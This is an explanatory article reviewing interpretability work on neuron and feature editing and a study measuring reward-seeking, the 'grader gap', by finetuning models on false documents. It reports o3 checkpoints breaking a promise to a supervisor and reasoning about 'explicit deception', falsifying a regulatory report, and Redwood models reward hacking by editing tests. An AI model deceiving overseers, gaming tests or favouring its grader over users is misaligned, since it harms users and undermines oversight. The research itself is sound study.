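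Copying more of the model's state worked much better. In another set of prompts, half of which asked for a random number, Huang and Liu replaced the entire residual stream at layer 29, just before the answer. Progress was 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, compared with −0.06 and −0.04 when they copied only the neuron on the same prompts. This isn't surprising, because the residual stream contains the contributions of every layer up to that point. But it does show that there was something to transfer, so the neuron's low scores must have another explanation.

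A test of earlier answers in the conversation gave a similar result. The model's earlier number substantially changed the neuron's activation, but copying that activation produced average progress of only about 0.001. Replacing everything the cache held about the earlier number gave 0.75 and 0.90 in a separate test, but the two tests used different prompts and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

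The neuron might matter more for other differences between prompts. Huang and Liu chose it because it responded to a change in the range of numbers, but these swaps involved changes in instructions and earlier answers.

### Control without explanation in other models

An edit can also control choices other than number choice without explaining how the model normally makes them. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B, meaning a pattern of activity that a separate program extracts from the model's state. This feature tends to be active when a question concerns a person, film, city or song the model lacks information about. Strongly increasing it raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

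Che and Li then ran two tests that use only natural values. Installation copies a component's value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't. Removal does the reverse. They express each result as a fraction of the natural difference between the two prompts:

| Model and component | Behaviour | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | Declining to answer | 0.12 | 0.07 |
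| Gemma, "known" feature | Declining to answer | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, average difference between known and unknown | Declining to answer | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama, average difference between known and unknown | Declining to answer | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Pythia, 147 features together | Matching verb to subject | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the last row, a set of components passes both tests. The Llama row shows why one test isn't enough. Adding the component's natural value nearly reproduced the behaviour, but removing it had little effect. A low removal score can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing component.

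In the Gemma case, strong steering worked partly by pushing the feature far beyond its natural range. This can't be the whole explanation for the number study, where the fixed edit was only a quarter as large as the typical difference in the neuron's activation between the ranges 1–30 and 1–35. The edit changed the answer because the model's top answers to that prompt were nearly tied. On prompts with a clear favourite, it changed the log-odds but not the answer.

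Liu, who also co-wrote the number study, examines how large an edit must be to change what a model does. If an edit adds t × v to a residual stream r, its relative size is g = t‖v‖/‖r‖, where ‖v‖ and ‖r‖ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers treated as vectors. The model rescales the residual stream before using it, so what matters is how far the edit turns it towards v. When v and r start at right angles, as they nearly do for most of the neurons Liu studied, this alignment is

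**alignment = g / √(1 + g²)**

The neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add does so only within a range of alignments. Below about 0.3, the model adds as usual. Above that, it multiplies, so "5 + 3 =" would produce 15, until the output becomes nonsense near 0.84. By the formula, the edit must be about 31% as large as the residual stream to change the behaviour, and it destroys the output at about 155%.

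Edits to ten random neurons in the same layer, scaled in the same way, never made the model multiply. So the neuron can control whether the model multiplies. But its normal contribution leaves the alignment near zero, well below the level at which behaviour changes. Liu concludes that such neurons select a behaviour that other parts of the model carry out. The model can already multiply, and the edit makes it do so at the wrong time.

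The theory is less successful at predicting which neurons can be used this way. Liu predicted for fifteen neurons whether any edit would change the behaviour before the output collapsed, and was right about eleven, one more than by predicting yes for every neuron.

A fuller explanation would identify enough components to account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether a chosen set of neurons still produced the behaviour when all the others were held at their average activations, and whether the behaviour disappeared when the chosen neurons were held at their averages instead. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Huang and Liu don't claim to have done this for number choice, and they don't explain why the model prefers 17.

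### Limits of the number study

All three models in the main tests belong to the Qwen3 family. Huang and Liu also searched Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b and found no single neuron in either that met their criterion. They traced the path from the edit to the second digit only in Qwen3-4B, mostly on the one nearly tied prompt.

To see whether the path recurs, Huang and Liu wrote twelve new requests for a number from 1 to 30. A wording qualified only if the model answered 17 without any edit and the edit left the first digit unchanged. Only one qualified, and they did not edit the model on the other eleven, so one in twelve is not a success rate. On the qualifying wording (the second new one in the table of log-odds), the last two layers again caused most of the difference between head 26 and the other heads, but the answer stayed at 17.

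Without the edit, the model answered 15 to five of those eleven prompts and 23, 25 and 5 to one each, and it ran out of space before answering the other three. It had favoured 17 on sixteen of the eighteen earlier prompts. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to change the model's default more readily than the fixed edit did, but the study does not identify what in the wording is responsible.

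## Can choices between equally good outputs reveal whose wishes a model follows?

OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about who wants what, rather than editing neurons, and recorded how the models' choices changed.

Python programmers often build lists with either a for-loop, which adds the items one at a time, or a list comprehension, which does the same job in a single line. On a routine task both produce the same list, so a model's skill doesn't decide which one it writes. If a model switches from loops to comprehensions after learning that someone prefers them, it is probably responding to that preference. The model's original habit is much weaker evidence of whose wishes it follows, since it may only reflect the code in its training data.

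Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) were most interested in the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. High scores alone don't show reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

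### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method separates the two by giving a model false information in which the grader and another party disagree:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model expands each description into 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
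3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on both sets of documents. They finetune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers record how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model might simply imitate the example.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the difference between the two copies the grader gap:

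**grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the rival prefers them**

In both cases, the other party prefers loops. Here are three invented examples with users as the rival:

| | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
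| Model G | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Model H | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Model F tends to follow the grader and model G tends to follow users. Model H is harder to interpret. It may ignore both parties, give them equal weight, or fail to recall the documents while writing code.

Before averaging results across tasks, the researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Model F's gap is 1.25 nats. A change from 90% to 97% is only 7 percentage points, but it is about the same size in log-odds, at 1.28 nats.

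The study also tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. The quotation marks don't affect how a program runs. The error-handling choice is less neutral, because one style returns a fallback value when something goes wrong and the other stops the program, and a user may need one rather than the other. The grader gap doesn't measure accuracy, so a change of style that introduced more bugs could produce the same gap.

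### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the researchers had taught a model only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and its use of them had risen from 50% to 80%. The model might have been trying to please the grader. It might also have inferred that users like comprehensions, an inference the researchers call belief transfer. Or thousands of documents about comprehensions might have made that style more salient.

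Belief transfer occurred in early experiments. In one, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. But behaviour shifted about as much whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which party a model had learned to please.

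Giving the two copies opposed beliefs helps with both problems. Each copy reads about both styles, so any extra salience should affect them similarly and largely cancel out. If a model has learned that users want loops, following users' wishes no longer explains why it writes comprehensions.

That second argument applies only to the rival named in the documents. When the rival is EU law, a model could still assume that users agree with the grader, so the comparison between the grader and users is the best evidence on whether a model puts the grader ahead of them.

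Even then, the model may not notice the conflict. When checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model explained their reasoning on four of the coding tests, they almost never mentioned anyone else's preference but mentioned the grader's far more often. In one published example, a checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes, and used single quotes. This shows that the checkpoint was sensitive to the grader's preference, but not that it decided to favour the grader over the leadership.

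### Testing the method on models with known training

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

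On the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. Training still moved the gap towards users on all four tests, which suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party a single model favours overall.

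Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them with RLVR on coding tasks, where they learned to reward hack by editing the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over three rivals, was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. With users as the only rival, the reward-hacking version's gap was 83 points, about the same as that of the model trained explicitly to please the grader.

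The other model, Kimi K2.5, went from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately found that Kimi learned reward hacking less strongly than gpt-oss-120b, which fits the smaller change. However, the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have less effect on a model that OpenAI didn't make. On one of the other tests, the hacking version of Kimi had smaller or negative gaps, although these estimates were very uncertain.

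These results are good evidence that the gap changes when training rewards pleasing a grader. They are weaker evidence about deeper motives, since a model could learn to look for signs of what a coding test rewards without having a similar tendency in other tasks.

### How the gap changed while o3 was training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. They tested the models on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these involved a conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

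Averaged over the 14 tasks, the grader gap rose during training against all three rivals. The results were less consistent on individual tasks. The table shows the estimated probability that the last checkpoint's gap was larger than the first's:

| Test | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
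| Coding with a promise at stake | over 0.99 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The probability of an increase was 0.62 for users against the leadership, 0.84 for the leadership against EU law, and 0.98 for users against EU law. The last gap probably grew too, but only slightly. If training had made the model more responsive to everyone in the documents, these three gaps should have grown about as much as those involving the grader.

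These probabilities account for chance differences between replies, but not for differences between training runs. The researchers finetuned each model only once, and all four checkpoints come from a single o3 run. In a separate check, they repeated one finetuning condition five times on a smaller model, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, and the researchers used an earlier version of their method.

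Part of the rise could come from better recall, since later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replies that correctly recalled at least one party's preference and didn't confuse the two. The average gap still rose against all three rivals. This weakens the recall explanation, but a reply could pass the filter by recalling only the grader's preference. The filter also kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's replies on each of the ten added tasks.

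Another possibility is that "grader" is more closely associated with code than "user" or "leadership" is, and that training on code strengthens this association. The researchers suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't yet done so.

### Why not state the preferences in the prompt?

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources than training dozens of models. Højmark and colleagues tried this with the first and last o3 checkpoints. Both favoured the grader, but the gap didn't consistently grow from the first to the last. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in higher-priority instructions, the first checkpoint had the larger gaps.

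The researchers think the models sometimes recognised the prompt as a test. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.5, a later model, had gaps of 40 and 19 points, which fell to −5 and −9 when the researchers added a short tag hinting at a hidden task. The o3 checkpoints, however, rarely showed clear cases of recognising the test and then going against the grader.

Højmark and colleagues prefer the finetuning results partly because they match the expectation that more reinforcement learning produces more reward-seeking. This is somewhat circular, because the finetuning results are also their main evidence that reward-seeking increased. Checks on models with known preferences don't fully settle which method to trust, because the prompt method also identified the right party when the researchers instructed a model to favour one. The results from Redwood's models are a better reason to trust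 the finetuning method, since they don't depend on any assumption about o3.

### When the choice involves honesty

Højmark and colleagues then replaced the style preferences with a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

The main test asks a model to complete a programming task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

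| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task. It then made the promise, described its plan as "explicit deception", and used the tool anyway. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

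The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the finetuning, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to 9%. The model may have assumed from the start that finishing the task was what counted.

A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Both honesty tests compared the grader only with the leadership, so they can't show whether the late checkpoint had also become more responsive to other parties.

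The style tests compare answers that can be equally good, such as a loop and a comprehension, but these tests compare keeping a promise with breaking one, which is worse. If correctness includes keeping promises, the documents changed how often the model was correct, so they affected output quality as well as output policy.

### Do style choices predict moral ones?

A model may follow the grader's wishes about quotation marks because doing so doesn't make its output worse. A preference that decides between equally good options may be too weak to matter when one is clearly better, as with the red and blue pots of money.

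Suppose that learning what the grader wants moves a model's log-odds by 1 nat in that direction. If the model had no preference between two styles, it would use comprehensions 73% of the time when the grader wanted them and 27% when the grader wanted the other style, a gap of 46 points. If the model favoured keeping a promise by 5 nats, it would break the promise 1.8% of the time when the grader wanted it broken and 0.2% when the grader wanted it kept, a gap of less than 2 points. The grader's wishes shift the log-odds equally in both cases, but only the style choice changes much.

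The late o3 checkpoint had no such preference for keeping its promise, since it usually broke the promise even before the finetuning. Safety training might create such a preference, so these results don't show how a released model would behave. Safety training also doesn't necessarily remove sensitivity to the grader on matters of style. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a version of the study on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite its safety training.

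In o3, the style gap and the honesty gap both grew between the early and late checkpoints. This is consistent with a common cause, but many other things change during reinforcement learning, and two checkpoints from one run can't show that the style gap predicts the honesty gap. A better test would measure both gaps in many models, including some with large style gaps and strong safety training.

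An experiment by Anthropic also gives some reason for caution. The same reader quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes suppressing the model's internal representation of being graded. The suppression mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. The two sets of results don't conflict, because making a model less aware of a grader is different from teaching it that the grader rewards dishonesty.

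The grader gap also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes how hard it is to distinguish these motives with honesty tests. The model in that work reasoned at such length about what the testers wanted it to think that its answers could be interpreted in almost any way.

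### What the finetuning itself may add

Every result comes from a model finetuned on thousands of false documents, but the conclusions are about the model before finetuning. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the two models on unrelated prompts, and some of their results suggest the finetuning changed more than the intended beliefs.

In a test with unrelated preferences, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a particular party did what that party wanted in 67% to 72% of cases before this finetuning, but in only 37% to 46% afterwards. They still favoured the right party over the others, but the finetuning had weakened the tendency it was meant to reveal. In the honesty test, both sets of documents made the early o3 checkpoint break its promise much less often. The researchers suspect that any mention of honesty made promise-keeping more salient.

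Differences between the documents could also affect the results. In one sample, the grader's preference comes with the statistic that solutions consistently using comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. A sample about OpenAI's leadership presents double quotes as a commitment that reflects the company's values. A model might treat the statistic as more relevant to writing good code, regardless of its attitude toward graders.

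The researchers argue that such differences can't explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents. Using the same documents rules out a constant bias, but a later checkpoint could respond more strongly to the same statistic. The researchers did ask the first and last checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The last checkpoint rated every party's documents slightly lower than the first did, so there was no sign that the grader's documents had become more believable than the rest.

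The models rarely expressed doubts about what they had read. The researchers used other models to scan about 80,000 replies, then reviewed the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. But a model could have doubts without writing them down. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers says that more capable models may be harder to fool with false documents.

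No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, though the team has released the documents, so other researchers could repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. In a follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team asks whether there are better ways to change a model's beliefs than training it on false documents. The team also suggests tracking the grader gap during training, because a rise could help identify when a model learns that the grader rewards something its developers don't want.
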